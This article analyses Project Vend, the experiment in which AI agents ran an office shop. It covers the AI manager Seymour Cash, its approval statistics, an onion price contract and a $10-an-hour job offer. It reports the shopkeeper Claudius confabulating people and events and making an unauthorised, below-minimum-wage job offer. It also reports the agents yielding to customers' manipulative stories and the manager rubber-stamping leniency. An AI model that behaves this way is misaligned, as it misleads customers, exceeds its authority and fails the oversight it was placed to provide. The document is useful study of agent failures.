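# The AI manager in Anthropic's Project Vend shop and why it failed to correct the AI shopkeeper

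## The shop, its early losses and the manager placed above the shopkeeper

Project Vend is an experiment in which Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, let an AI run a small shop in Anthropic's offices. The shop opened in spring 2025 and lost money, in large part because the AI shopkeeper, Claudius, had trouble refusing customers' requests. The two companies then placed a second AI above Claudius, a chief executive called Seymour Cash, to oversee the shop's finances. Seymour Cash stopped some of Claudius's errors but more often approved them, and occasionally repeated one in a stronger form.

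Claudius and Seymour Cash were both agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act (send messages, set prices, place orders) as well as answer questions. Both ran on versions of Claude, so one Claude was supervising another.

The shop grew out of Vending-Bench, a test Andon Labs released in February 2025 in which a language model runs a simulated vending machine business. Andon's founders wanted to try the same thing with real goods and real people, and Anthropic, already a client, offered them the space. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, recalled in *Reality*, a June 2026 interview on the Latent Space podcast, that the first version took about three days to build because they could reuse most of the benchmark's code. Anthropic wanted to measure how long AI models can work without a person stepping in. *Project Vend*, the company's first report on the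 shop, argues that the models' economic usefulness depends on this and that a snack business is an inexpensive way to measure it.

### From a Slack message to the fridge

Anthropic's video about the project, transcribed in Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business*, uses an order for Swedish candy as an example. An employee asks Claudius for the candy on Slack, a workplace messaging app. Claudius searches for the product, emails wholesalers to find a source and a cost, and sets a price. Once the employee agrees, Claudius places the order and the wholesaler ships it. Claudius then asks Andon Labs to send someone to collect the parcel, take it to the office and load it into the machine. When this is done, Claudius messages the employee, who picks up the candy and pays.

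People did more of the work than this suggests. In the first version, Andon Labs itself played the wholesaler, though Claudius had no indication of this, and the email tool could not send real emails. *What Is Claude?*, a New Yorker article by Lewis-Kraus with independent reporting on the early shop, describes the arrangement a little differently, saying that messages to wholesalers went to Andon Labs' staff first. Later Claudius could browse real shopping sites, but Anthropic still withheld any means of payment, so it had to check with a human before every purchase. As of November 2025, according to CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, staff reviewed purchase requests, stepped in when Claudius got stuck and did all the physical labour. Refunds also needed a person, at least in the multi-agent deployment described in Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025).

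So a human acted as the intermediary between the agents and the shop's suppliers. None of these accounts describes a human who approved each price or discount before a customer got it. Claudius could quote prices in Slack, change them on the iPad that served as a checkout, and hand out discount codes on its own. These prices and discounts caused much of the shop's losses.

### The first month

Anthropic's phase one lasted about a month and used a single agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets on top of it and the iPad. Claudius had a web search tool, the email tool, access to Slack and control over prices. It also had a tool for keeping notes, because the shop's full history would not have fitted in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time.

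An agent's system prompt is the set of standing instructions it gets before any conversation starts. Claudius's prompt made it the owner of a vending machine, gave it the task of generating profits by stocking popular products, and included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. Claudius lost money even though it had this explicit profit goal from the first day, before the manager was introduced.

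Claudius lost the most money by selling below cost. An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a metal prized for its density, and colleagues began ordering them too. Claudius quoted prices without first finding out what the cubes cost, then bought a large batch and sold them at a loss. This caused the shop's steepest single fall in value, which Lewis-Kraus puts at 17% of net worth on one day in April. Claudius also passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind.

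Employees also talked Claudius into numerous discount codes over Slack, and it let other customers use those codes to lower prices it had already quoted. In the video that Learning Library transcribes, one employee describes persuading Claudius that he was "Anthropic's preeminent legal influencer" and so deserved a 10% discount code for his followers. When someone made an expensive purchase and mentioned the code, Claudius rewarded the employee with a free tungsten cube. Other employees soon claimed to be influencers too.

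An employee asked Claudius whether a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made sense when 99% of its customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius agreed that this was an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced a plan to end discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. Claudius could be persuaded to make the right decision but did not stick to it, which is the sort of failure a permanent supervisor might fix.

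Claudius also confabulated, meaning that it confidently stated things with no basis in its records or in fact. For a time it told customers to pay into a nonexistent account on Venmo, a payment app. A much stranger case began on March 31, 2025, when Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with a "Sarah" at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home address of the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The episode ended after Claudius noticed that it was April Fools' Day and explained its behavior as a prank, citing a meeting with Anthropic's security team that had never taken place. Anthropic does not know what triggered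 the episode.

Anthropic speculated that Claude gave the discounts because it had been trained to be a helpful assistant, which makes a model try to satisfy whoever is talking to it. In a shop, that person is nearly always a customer who wants to pay less. Anthropic proposed stronger prompts, better tools and, in the longer run, training for business. In the same report, it still judged that AI middle managers, meaning AIs that tell humans what to order and stock, were plausibly on the horizon. The next version of the shop had an AI middle manager that managed another AI instead of humans.

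### A chief executive for Claudius

Anthropic's second report on the shop, *Project Vend* (2025), covers what the company calls phase two, though the company acknowledges that there was no clean break and that the builders kept changing the system throughout. They upgraded the model from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5, and gave Claudius new instructions and better tools. The business also expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to the company's offices in New York and London.

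As the shop gained customers, a single Claudius could no longer keep up. Axel Backlund, the other founder of Andon Labs, told Latent Space that one running agent might face ten Slack conversations at once, each about a different order, and had to jump between them as messages came in. Andon Labs split Claudius into parallel branches, each handling its own conversation with its own context. The branches shared some memory, so customers still had the impression of dealing with one shopkeeper. Andon Labs also added Clothius, an agent that designed and ordered custom merchandise such as T-shirts, hats and a popular stress ball.

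The manager, Seymour Cash, sat above these agents. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes Anthropic's diagram of the system as having the manager at the top, with Slack channels running from it to Claudius, Clothius and the human staff. The manager could therefore talk with customers directly as well as see Claudius's figures. According to the video, Claudius was meant to deal with employees while Seymour Cash looked after the long-term health of the business.

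Petersson said that Claudius "wasn't really prioritizing financials" and, being a helpful assistant, said yes when someone asked for a free item. Andon Labs therefore built another agent to keep track of it and prompted the new agent "super hard to be super capitalistic" and always put profit first. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, gave CBS News a similar reason. He said employees kept scamming the shop (one got $200 out of Claudius by claiming that it had already committed to a discount), and the AI chief executive was there to stop Claudius from ruining the business. He said the two agents would negotiate a price to offer the employee.

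The manager had a special tool for setting "objectives and key results", a common corporate method that pairs a goal with a number to measure it by. Anthropic's examples are an order to sell 100 items in a week and an aim of making no transactions at a loss. Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel set up for the agents, where the two also discussed strategy. A message from Seymour Cash to Claudius contains two further rules: "All financial decisions require CEO approval. No pricing under 50% margin."

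Read strictly, the second rule requires a price of at least twice the cost, because a 50% margin normally means that profit is half the selling price. A drink that costs the shop $2 must sell for at least $4, and one already priced at $4 cannot be discounted. The rule does not cover refunds or store credits, and both went up after the manager arrived, even as discounts fell. Only the approval rule could have blocked them, and its strictness depends on the agent giving the approvals.

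It is also unclear who made these two rules. They come from the manager's message, and Anthropic has not published the manager's system prompt. The humans may have written the rules into that prompt, or Seymour Cash may have composed them under a general instruction to be tough. The same message sets a revenue target of $15,000 for the third quarter, reports $2,649.20 so far and gives the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is about $64 too little. The target was ambitious, since Andon Labs put the total sales of all seven of its machines, at several companies, at a little over $14,000 as of late August 2025.

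No source gives the manager's start date, but summer 2025 is a fair estimate. Anthropic's first report, published on June 27, 2025, mentioned improved tools for Claudius but no chief executive. The message about the third quarter presumably dates from July, August or September. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Autonomous Organizations* seems to come from the same summer, since it refers to the launch of the model Grok 4 as recent, and it describes a customer who claimed to cast 164,000 votes in the ballot Claudius organised to choose the manager's name. Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September, so the manager must have run on an older model in its first months. Anthropic published its second report on December 18, 2025, and the manager was still in place in June 2026, running on a newer version of Sonnet. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run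 vending machine* that the project had by then led to AI-run stores and cafes.

### Where the evidence comes from

Nearly everything known about Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive, comes from the two companies that built it. Those companies chose what to publish, although Anthropic's assessment of Seymour Cash is harsh.

Anthropic's second report has the only figures on the manager's decisions. They are mostly ratios, such as a percentage fall in discounts, without the underlying counts or measurement dates. The report's profit chart combines all locations. Most seriously, Anthropic introduced the manager around the same time as new models, tools and instructions, and did not run the same shop over the same weeks without a manager. The report can therefore show that discounts fell after Seymour Cash was in place, but not how much of the fall the manager caused.

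The interviews are most useful for learning why Andon Labs built each thing and what it hoped for. They are weaker on detail, since the founders were talking casually about events a year old. Petersson remembers phase one as running on Sonnet 3.5, but Anthropic's report, written at the time, lists 3.7. The founders also told Latent Space that they skim the logs, sometimes have models read them, and are probably missing some things.

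The only outside test of the manager took place in the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal, which Anthropic invited to try the setups from both phases. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Stern, 2025), the newspaper's account, reports that the shop lost hundreds of dollars and gave away a PlayStation. According to Futurism's summary, the trial lasted three weeks. The reporters had no stake in the product, which strengthens the evidence. But they were red teaming, or trying to make the system fail in order to find its weaknesses, as Anthropic's own employees had done for months. Such tests can show that an error is possible, but they reveal little about how often it would happen with ordinary customers.

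Andon Labs' safety report, released on August 28, 2025, prints excerpts from the agents' messages and private reasoning, which give the closest published view of an AI manager at work. Andon Labs trimmed the conversations and removed identifying details. The report describes one deployment, at an unnamed site, where two agents ran daily operations under a chief executive. Several details suggest that this was the Project Vend shop. The hierarchy matches Claudius, Clothius and Seymour Cash, and a mention of Fitness SF points to San Francisco. The chief executive also often uses the word "empire", which appears in Seymour Cash's message about the third quarter.

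The unnamed chief executive in the safety report is probably Seymour Cash, but this is an inference, and any case that rests on that report alone depends on it. Andon Labs had machines at several AI companies, so the report could be describing a different shop. The trading name Vendings and Stuff does not settle the matter, because an agent running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b also uses it in the same report. The dates are slightly puzzling too. According to the safety report, the three agents had been working together "for months" by late August, which would put the manager in place by about the end of June. Anthropic's report from around that time does not mention a manager, but this may be because it dealt with phase one only.

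## Discounts, refunds and store credits: what the manager refused and what it approved

Anthropic reports that after the manager, Seymour Cash, arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away fell by half. The manager also denied more than one hundred requests from Claudius for what Anthropic calls lenient financial treatment of customers, but it approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

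Nobody has published counts for any other part of the manager's work. These few numbers are enough for some useful calculations, but they aren't enough to determine whether the shop was better off.

### What follows from the ratio

Anthropic doesn't give the total number of approvals, but over one hundred denials and about eight approvals for each make roughly 800 approvals, and probably somewhat more. Claudius must therefore have made at least 900 requests or so. The manager approved about eight out of every nine, or 89%. A ratio of 7.5 approvals per denial would give 88%, and a ratio of 8.5 would give just under 90%.

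An approval rate this high is hard to reconcile with the 80% fall in discounts. If Claudius had kept asking for every discount it used to give and the manager had approved 89% of them, discounts would have fallen by only 11%. Refusals could explain the whole drop only if nearly all of them were for discounts and the shop had been giving few discounts to begin with. For example, 100 refusals would have cut discounts by 80% if there would otherwise have been 125. In that case, only 25 of the 800 approvals were for discounts.

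It seems more likely that many discounts disappeared before any request reached the manager, perhaps because Claudius offered fewer once it had to ask. That would be a benefit of having a manager, but it wouldn't show up in a count of refusals. Anthropic also says that, independently of the manager, better prompts made Claudius less prone to unwise discounts and employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals. Some of the leniency only changed form, since Anthropic says the manager gave refunds and credits in place of discounts.

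Some discounts may also have bypassed the manager, since no source describes software that enforced its approval rule. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists giving discounts against explicit instructions as a common mistake of its shopkeeping agents. The 900 requests that Claudius sent the manager may therefore not be all the ones it should have sent.

The manager's refusals seem to have held, and the larger weakness in phase two was that it made so few of them. Over months of running two operations agents under a chief executive, Andon Labs saw no operations agent try to overrule or sidestep the chief executive's decision. The nearest thing to an exception is a later incident that Axel Backlund described to Latent Space in June 2026, in which Claudius missed an order but did not defy it. Seymour Cash wanted to buy an item itself and told Claudius not to. Claudius had already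 started the checkout, did not see the message in time and cheerfully reported that it had just placed the order. Seymour Cash replied that this was the third time Claudius had failed to follow its orders.

### Why a refund can cost more than a discount

Anthropic objected to the refunds and credits because both led to "entirely forgone revenue", whereas a discount takes away some or all of the profit on an item. Suppose the shop buys a mug for $6 and sells it for $12, the lowest price that the manager's 50% margin rule allows. With a 25% discount, the customer pays $9 and the shop still makes $3. If the customer instead pays $12, complains, and gets a full refund while keeping the mug, the shop loses the $6 it spent on the mug. Compared with an ordinary sale, the discount costs the shop $3 and the refund costs it $12.

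Refunds are not always this expensive. If Claudius never ordered the mug, refunding the $12 loses the shop only the $6 profit it would have made. If the customer returns the mug unused, the shop can sell it to someone else. A $12 store credit costs the shop the full $12 if the customer spends it on a mug they would otherwise have paid for, $6 if they would not have bought the mug without the credit, and nothing if they forget to use it. Anthropic describes refunds and credits as entirely forgone revenue, which fits the worst of these cases.

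Store credits are also risky because an agent can issue them for any amount, whatever the customer has paid. Andon Labs describes a case at an unnamed site where an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.0 held a "Happy Hour" with everything priced at $1. The agent offered one customer $50 of store credit for $1. Another customer asked for a thousand of these. The agent first took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000. After the customer asked it to do the math correctly, it agreed to $50,000 of credit and let the customer pay the $1,000 bill from that credit. Andon Labs puts the direct loss at $49,000, more than three times what its seven machines had sold in total. The agent later cancelled orders from the promotion, so the actual loss was probably much smaller. The account mentions no manager, so it is evidence about credits and not about Seymour Cash. But it shows how large a loss credits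 can cause, which matters when a manager approves twice as many of them as before.

The margin rule did not limit refunds or store credits. Selling the $12 mug for $9 breaks the rule, but selling it for $12 and giving the customer a $3 credit does not, even though the customer ends up nearly as well off. One of the manager's sample objectives, to make no transactions at a loss, has the same gap if each sale is judged by its price alone. There is no evidence that the agents switched to refunds and credits to get around the rules, but a manager that checked prices and still tended to favor customers would produce roughly the pattern Anthropic reports.

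### Whether the shop came out ahead

The savings and costs are easier to compare when both are measured in item prices. This comparison assumes that all items have the same price and that each refund or credit costs the shop that full price. D, G, R and C are the numbers of discounts, gifts (free items), refunds and credits before the manager arrived, and d is the average discount as a share of the price.

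Discounts used to cost the shop D × d item prices, so removing 80% of them saves 0.8 × D × d. Halving the gifts saves 0.5 × G. Tripling the refunds adds 2R to the shop's costs, because there are now 3R where there used to be R, and doubling the credits adds C. The shop breaks even when

0.8 × D × d + 0.5 × G = 2R + C

The shop gained from the changes if the left side is larger and lost if the right side is. The table works through one case using invented starting numbers, although the 25% average discount matches the staff discount Claudius offered in phase one.

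| | Before | After | Cost of each, in item prices | Change in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts | 100 | 20 | 0.25 | −20 |
| Gifts | 10 | 5 | 1 | −5 |
| Refunds | 5 | 15 | 1 | +10 |
| Credits | 15 | 30 | 1 | +15 |
| Total | | | | 0 |

In this imaginary shop, giving 80 fewer discounts saves the equivalent of 25 item prices, but the extra costs come to the same amount, so the shop is no better off.

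The result changes easily with the assumed figures. If the average discount had been 50%, the savings would rise to 45 item prices and the shop would be 20 ahead. If the shop had started with 15 refunds instead of the table's 5, the extra costs would rise to 45 and it would be 20 behind. Refunds matter most because, with discounts of 25%, each refund in the "before" column adds a cost of 2 item prices while each discount in that column saves only 0.2, so one refund cancels out the savings from ten discounts.

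Anthropic published none of these starting numbers. Accounts of phase one describe many discounts but barely mention refunds. Employees made up their own discount codes, and one worker got 100% off, according to Lewis-Kraus. If the shop really gave dozens of discounts for every refund, and not many credits, it came out ahead on this calculation. But a journalist is more likely to write about a made-up discount code than about a refund for a missing bag of sweets, so the lack of reported refunds is weak evidence that they were rare. Anthropic also does not explain whether it counted a 100% discount, which is in effect a free item, as a discount or a gift.

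A more serious gap is that Anthropic does not say whether its percentages compare raw counts or rates, such as refunds per hundred sales, which matters because the shop was growing. In the same imaginary shop, a doubling of sales alone would have produced 200 discounts, 20 gifts, 10 refunds and 30 credits. If the percentages compare raw counts, the shop actually gave 20, 5, 15 and 30. Relative to sales, credits were unchanged and refunds rose by half. The shop saved 60 item prices on discounts and gifts and paid 5 more in refunds, so it is 55 ahead. Anthropic's percentages therefore fit both a shop that gained nothing and one that gained a great deal. Anthropic also does not say which weeks it compared or how much sales grew between them.

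The extra costs in the table would fall from 25 to 12.5 if the average refund or credit cost only half an item price, say because many refunds were for orders that Claudius never placed and some credits went unspent. The remaining discounts may also have lost the shop less money than the old ones, because prices tended to be higher in phase two. In phase one, Claudius sometimes set prices below cost even before any discount. In phase two, an employee quoted by CBS News complained of having spent $15 on 120 grams of Swedish Fish, a price at which a shop can still make a profit after a 25% discount.

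Several of these points favour the manager more than Anthropic's own verdict does. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started to make money in spite of the manager. Its opinion deserves some weight, because it had the underlying figures and no obvious reason to be unfair to an agent running on its own model. But it wrote only "may" and showed no calculation. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* dates the shop's steady weekly profits to October 2025, after the models and tools had also changed, so the accounts don't show the manager's net effect on the shop's finances, which remains unknown.

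### How the manager came to make exceptions

Interviews with Andon Labs' founders help explain the approvals. In August 2025 Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that the manager, prompted to be "like an evil, super efficient CEO", was very focused on profits. In June 2026 he told Latent Space that it had been very strict in the beginning, but that the arrangement had not worked as well as Andon Labs hoped because the two agents "still agreed with each other a lot".

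In a typical exchange, Backlund said, Seymour Cash started out tough and kept track of the margins. Claudius would then say that a particular customer was in a difficult situation and should get a discount, and the manager would reply, in Backlund's paraphrase, "Oh, actually yes. Let's do this exception." As the two agents kept talking, they eventually came to hold much the same view. Petersson suspects that both were still helpful assistants underneath, regardless of their prompts.

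This could happen without the manager giving up its rules, because its approval rule let it waive its margin rule. It could insist on a 50% margin in general and still approve one special case after another. Special cases came up easily in an office full of people who enjoyed telling the shopkeeper stories. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution about a customer who pleaded poverty, mentioned lost food stamps and asked for a free bag of chips, which Claudius handed over. With a manager in place, a story like this would have reached Seymour Cash second-hand, from Claudius, which would already have accepted it. No source describes the manager questioning a customer or checking the shop's records before it granted an exception.

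Logan Graham's account of price negotiations, in a November 2025 interview for the CBS programme 60 Minutes, sounds like a more favourable description of much the same process. But negotiation fits badly with a minimum margin. If the manager starts from the lowest price its rule allows and Claudius argues for less on the customer's behalf, any compromise breaks the rule. For example, if a customer wants the $12 mug for $6 and the agents split the difference, the mug sells for $9, a 25% discount.

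That is still better for the shop than $6, which Claudius alone might have accepted. A manager that always compromises can make discounts smaller while approving almost every request. Anthropic reports the number of approvals but not the amounts, and it does not explain how it classed requests that the manager granted only in part. Some of the 800 approvals may have been for less than Claudius first asked, in which case the manager limited Claudius more than its approval rate suggests.

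Backlund was summarising many conversations from memory, a year or so later, and he paraphrased the two agents. He did not estimate how often an exchange ended in an exception, although an approval rate of 89% fits his description well. It is also unclear what he meant by "initially". The manager may have started each conversation strictly and softened as it went on, or it may have been strict for its first few weeks and lenient afterwards. If it was strict only in those first weeks, the 89% average would hide a period when it did its job fairly well. Monthly figures would show which it was, but Anthropic gives only the one ratio.

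### How many of the requests were reasonable

The manager's job was to say no, but some of the requests it received were surely reasonable, so an 89% approval rate does not by itself show that it was too lenient. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that Andon Labs' agents would readily tell a customer that an order was on its way when they had not yet contacted the supplier. A customer who has paid for such an order is owed a refund, which even a strict manager would approve.

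A new payment tool probably made these refunds more common. In phase two Anthropic let Claudius create payment links, so that it could collect the money before placing an order. This protected the shop from customers who ordered things and then did not pay, but it also meant the shop had more money to return when an order fell through. In the same message as the margin rule, the manager told Claudius to monitor tungsten quotes for "urgent service recovery". Service recovery in business means making amends to a customer after something has gone wrong, so at least part of the leniency may have been compensation for the shop's own mistakes.

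The requests may also have improved over time. If the manager refused the most extravagant ones early on, Claudius could have stopped making them, and the approval rate would have risen without the manager becoming more lenient. The steep fall in discounts fits this explanation. But in phase one Claudius had announced the end of discount codes and brought them back within days, so it may not have remembered a refusal for long. The model upgrade during phase two could also have improved the requests. Backlund said in 2026 that Claudius had become better at not quoting prices that were too low, so a strict manager was less necessary.

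This charitable reading seems to cover only part of the 800 approvals. Anthropic could see the requests and described them as requests for lenient treatment, which doesn't fit refunds that the shop owed. Backlund's typical case was a discount for a customer with a hard-luck story. Andon Labs also published private reasoning from a chief executive agent, probably Seymour Cash, written when customers wanted refunds and the humans who paid them out had not responded for more than 30 minutes. The reasoning treats the delay as a catastrophe for the business, and the published excerpt doesn't address whether the customers should get their money back.

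A request could also look reasonable but rest on a lie. If Claudius had passed on to its manager the false claim about an earlier discount that cost the shop $200, the request would have looked like a matter of keeping the shop's word, and a manager that did not check would have approved it. Even someone who had read all the requests would find the approvals hard to judge, because they would have to compare each request with the shop's orders and earlier messages to find out whether the customer's story was true. Anthropic has not published such a comparison, and its report includes no example of a request for leniency alongside the manager's answer.

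## Bad deals: the onion price contract and the unauthorised job offer

Anthropic published the answer that Seymour Cash, the AI manager, gave to an unusual proposal for a contract on the price of onions. Cash approved a bad deal and wrote its terms, and the answer is detailed enough to work out what the shop stood to gain and lose. In another case, Claudius offered an employee a paid job guarding the fridge and mentioned the manager only after someone objected. Human employees stopped both deals.

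### How the onion deal came about

A product engineer asked Claudius to consider a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Anthropic does not print Claudius's reply but reports that neither Claudius nor Seymour Cash saw any problem. Seymour Cash answered the engineer enthusiastically and listed two wholesale suppliers. One charged between $0.50 and $0.80 a pound in bulk, and the other gave prices only on request.

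The manager proposed fixing the price at $0.65 a pound for 400 pounds, or $260 in total. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January. If they cost more than $0.65 a pound, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if they cost less, the engineer would pay the shop. The manager planned to get exact quotes from both suppliers and added, "This model could work for other bulk sourcing!"

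Another employee then told the agents that the deal would break the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958. Seymour Cash cancelled it, apologised for "the initial overreach" and promised to stick to legal bulk sourcing.

The engineer's request sounds like an ordinary advance order, in which the shop would deliver onions in January at an agreed price. Under the manager's terms, the shop would never own or deliver any onions and would only pay or receive the difference in price, which made the deal a bet. This may not have been the manager's own idea, since other messages could have come between the request and the answer. But the manager wrote it into the terms, and it made the deal worse for the shop, financially and legally.

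### What the contract could have cost

If onions cost P dollars a pound in January, the shop's gain or loss is 400 × (0.65 − P) dollars. The table gives the result for several prices.

| January price per pound | Engineer pays supplier | Settlement | Engineer's total cost | Shop's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | $160 | Engineer pays shop $100 | $260 | +$100 |
| $0.50 | $200 | Engineer pays shop $60 | $260 | +$60 |
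| $0.65 | $260 | None | $260 | $0 |
| $0.80 | $320 | Shop pays engineer $60 | $260 | −$60 |
| $0.90 | $360 | Shop pays engineer $100 | $260 | −$100 |
| $1.30 | $520 | Shop pays engineer $260 | $260 | −$260 |

The engineer ends up paying $260 whatever the onions cost. The shop is in effect giving away free insurance against expensive onions. If the price is equally likely to rise or fall by any given amount, the shop breaks even on average. The most it can gain is $260, if onions became free, but its loss has no upper limit.

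The Decoder wrote that the agents sensed a clever hedge. A hedge offsets a risk someone already has, so the contract was a hedge for an engineer who planned to buy onions. The shop had no onion price risk to offset, and the manager was offering to take some on.

The $0.65 price also had little basis. It was the midpoint of one supplier's range, and the manager had no firm quote from anyone. The manager planned to get quotes, but they would not have made the deal a good one. If a supplier had promised a firm price for January, the engineer could have accepted it without involving the shop. If the suppliers had quoted only current prices, the shop would still have borne the risk of a rise.

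The terms did not specify whose January price would count. The engineer could apparently choose the supplier, the day and the kind of onion, and then report the price to the shop. If the engineer had bought organic onions at $1.50 a pound, the shop would have owed $340. The manager also did not ask for a deposit, so if prices fell, the shop would have had to collect what the engineer owed. These were obvious weaknesses in an office where employees had already talked Claudius out of money with invented stories.

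The manager's own 50% margin rule should have led it to a different offer. Onions that cost $0.65 a pound would have to sell for at least $1.30, or $520 for the whole order. An ordinary advance order at that price would have made the shop $260 if costs stayed the same, and lost money only if the wholesale price more than doubled by January. The engineer might well have refused, but then the shop would have lost nothing. The contract the manager offered had no margin. Perhaps the manager did not think the rule applied, because the shop was not selling anything. Refunds and store credits avoided the rule in the same way.

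The amounts were small. A $100 loss is about a quarter of the $408.75 in revenue that the manager had once praised Claudius for bringing in on a single day. But the manager wanted to reuse the model for other bulk orders, and each new contract would have added risk without bringing in a fee.

### Whether the contract was illegal

Congress passed the Onion Futures Act to stop trading in onion futures, which are standardised, exchange-traded contracts to buy or sell onions at a fixed price on a later date. In 1955, two traders cornered the Chicago onion market and then flooded it. The price of a 50-pound bag fell from $2.75 that August to 10 cents the following March.

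Congress first tried to regulate trading in onion futures in 1955, according to *Chicago Mercantile Exchange v. Tieken* (Huffman, 1959), the court opinion that upheld the ban. Prices kept swinging, and committees in both houses concluded that speculation in futures was disturbing the price of actual onions. The House committee accepted that growers could use futures to protect themselves against falling prices, but found that few could afford to do so on a large scale. The Chicago exchange sued about two weeks after the ban became law and lost in November 1959.

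The Act bans contracts for the sale of onions for future delivery only if they are made "on or subject to the rules of any board of trade", according to the official text on govinfo, the US government's document site. That is narrower than Anthropic's statement that it "very specifically bans contracts of this nature", and than The Decoder's description of it as a ban on speculating on the future price of onions. The maximum penalty is a $5,000 fine. In 2010 Congress extended the ban to futures on cinema box office receipts but kept the wording about boards of trade.

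The Onion Futures Act uses terms as defined in the Commodity Exchange Act, the main US law on commodity trading. That law, also on govinfo, defines a board of trade as an organised exchange or other trading facility, meaning a place or system where many participants can trade by accepting each other's bids and offers. Its definitions exclude electronic systems that only let participants negotiate deals by exchanging messages. Slack fits that exclusion well when an engineer and a shop use it to agree terms.

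The Onion Futures Act therefore almost certainly did not cover the contract. The judge's account of the law's history also supports this reading, because Congress was worried about exchange speculation that moved prices for growers across the country, and a private deal over 400 pounds of onions could not do that.

The rules on swaps come closer, and they describe the manager's proposed contract fairly well. Under the Commodity Exchange Act, a swap can be an agreement to exchange payments based on the price of a commodity or other property, if it shifts the risk of a price change without transferring ownership of the property. The law exempts sales of physical goods with delayed delivery, as long as the parties intend the delivery to happen. *Searching for Swap Regulation Relief under Dodd-Frank* (2012), a briefing from the law firm Holland & Knight, calls this the "forward contract exclusion".

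An advance order for onions would probably have qualified for this exemption, although the exemption covers commodities and the Act's definition of a commodity expressly excludes onions. The manager's version would have had a much weaker claim in any case, because the shop was never going to deliver anything.

Another part of the Act, on govinfo, bars anyone except an "eligible contract participant" from entering into a swap outside a designated exchange. An individual generally needs more than $10 million in discretionary investments to qualify, or more than $5 million if the swap is meant to manage a risk from something they own or owe. A company can qualify with more than $10 million in total assets. Anthropic would easily qualify if it legally owned the shop, but most engineers would not, so under a literal reading of the law the engineer would be the offender.

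A regulator might well decide not to treat a $260 arrangement between an office shop and a customer as a swap. The colleague who objected was probably wrong about the Onion Futures Act, but the contract may have been unlawful for a different reason, which arose from settling the deal in cash. The engineer's original request did not mention cash settlement.

### How the manager took the objection

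Anthropic does not report that either agent checked the law before the manager cancelled the contract. The Act's opening sentence mentions boards of trade, so a brief check would have raised doubts. Seymour Cash seems to have accepted the colleague's objection as readily as it had accepted the engineer's proposal.

Cancelling was still the right decision. The shop could expect no profit from the contract, so even a small legal risk was a good reason to drop it, and a human manager without a lawyer might have done the same. But in its apology the AI manager mentioned only the law, not the price risk, the missing fee or the margin rule, so there is little reason to think it would have turned down a similar deal for another vegetable.

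Suppose the engineer had then asked for the same contract on 400 pounds of potatoes. The Onion Futures Act does not mention potatoes, so the colleague's objection would no longer apply, but the shop would face the same kind of loss. The contract would also look more clearly like a swap, because the Commodity Exchange Act lists potatoes as a commodity.

A manager that accepts legal objections without checking them could also abandon good decisions. For example, a customer who disliked a price increase might claim that it broke an obscure law. Anthropic describes no such case.

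The manager approved the onion deal, wrote terms that exposed the shop to risk without charging a fee, and suggested that the shop use those terms again. A human colleague stopped the deal, and the manager only carried out the cancellation. Getting quotes might have led the manager to reconsider, but its message shows no sign that it was looking for reasons to refuse.

Employees also tried to profit by buying gold bars from the shop below market value, but Anthropic does not report what part the manager played.

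### A security officer at $10 an hour

A member of Anthropic's Education team told Claudius that several people had been taking items from the fridge without paying. Claudius asked what they had taken so that it could message them and demand payment, although it did not know who they were. It then asked the employee to become its security officer and began negotiating an hourly wage.

Claudius offered $10 an hour, below California's 2025 minimum wage of $16.50. Another employee pointed out that the offer was too low and that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. Claudius backed off and replied, "This would need CEO approval anyway…"

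The manager, Seymour Cash, had told Claudius that all financial decisions required its approval. If that rule was already in force, Claudius should have consulted Seymour Cash before discussing a wage, but Anthropic does not date the incident. The employee who objected stopped the error, and Anthropic does not report that the manager ever heard about the offer. As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, the manager did not limit, approve or worsen the error.

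A competent manager could have rejected the offer on cost alone. Seymour Cash's message praising the day's revenue implies a daily target of about $197. At a 50% margin, meeting that target would leave about $98 after paying for the goods. Eight hours of guarding would cost $80 at $10 an hour, or $132 at the legal minimum wage. This would use up most or all of the day's profit, so the thefts would have to be very large to justify it.

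Claudius probably ignored the approval rule, or did not think of it, until the rule offered a convenient way to back down. In Anthropic's account, it brought up approval only after the objection. Blaming the missing approval also let Claudius avoid admitting that it had no authority to make the offer. It may have intended to ask for approval before finalising anything, as a human shop assistant might sound out a candidate before going to the boss, but then it should have told the employee that the offer was provisional.

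The manager's approval would not have solved either problem the second employee raised. A $10 wage would still have been illegal, and no source suggests that Seymour Cash had the power to hire people.

Claudius asked the manager about 900 times for permission to treat customers leniently. It may have recognised that discounts and refunds needed the manager's approval without recognising that a job offer did too. If so, the approval rule worked worst for unfamiliar decisions, where a second opinion would have been especially useful. One incident can't establish this, but it shows how easily Claudius could make a commitment without the manager. Andon Labs could have built a checkout that blocked discounts until Seymour Cash approved them, but Claudius could offer someone a wage just by sending a Slack message.

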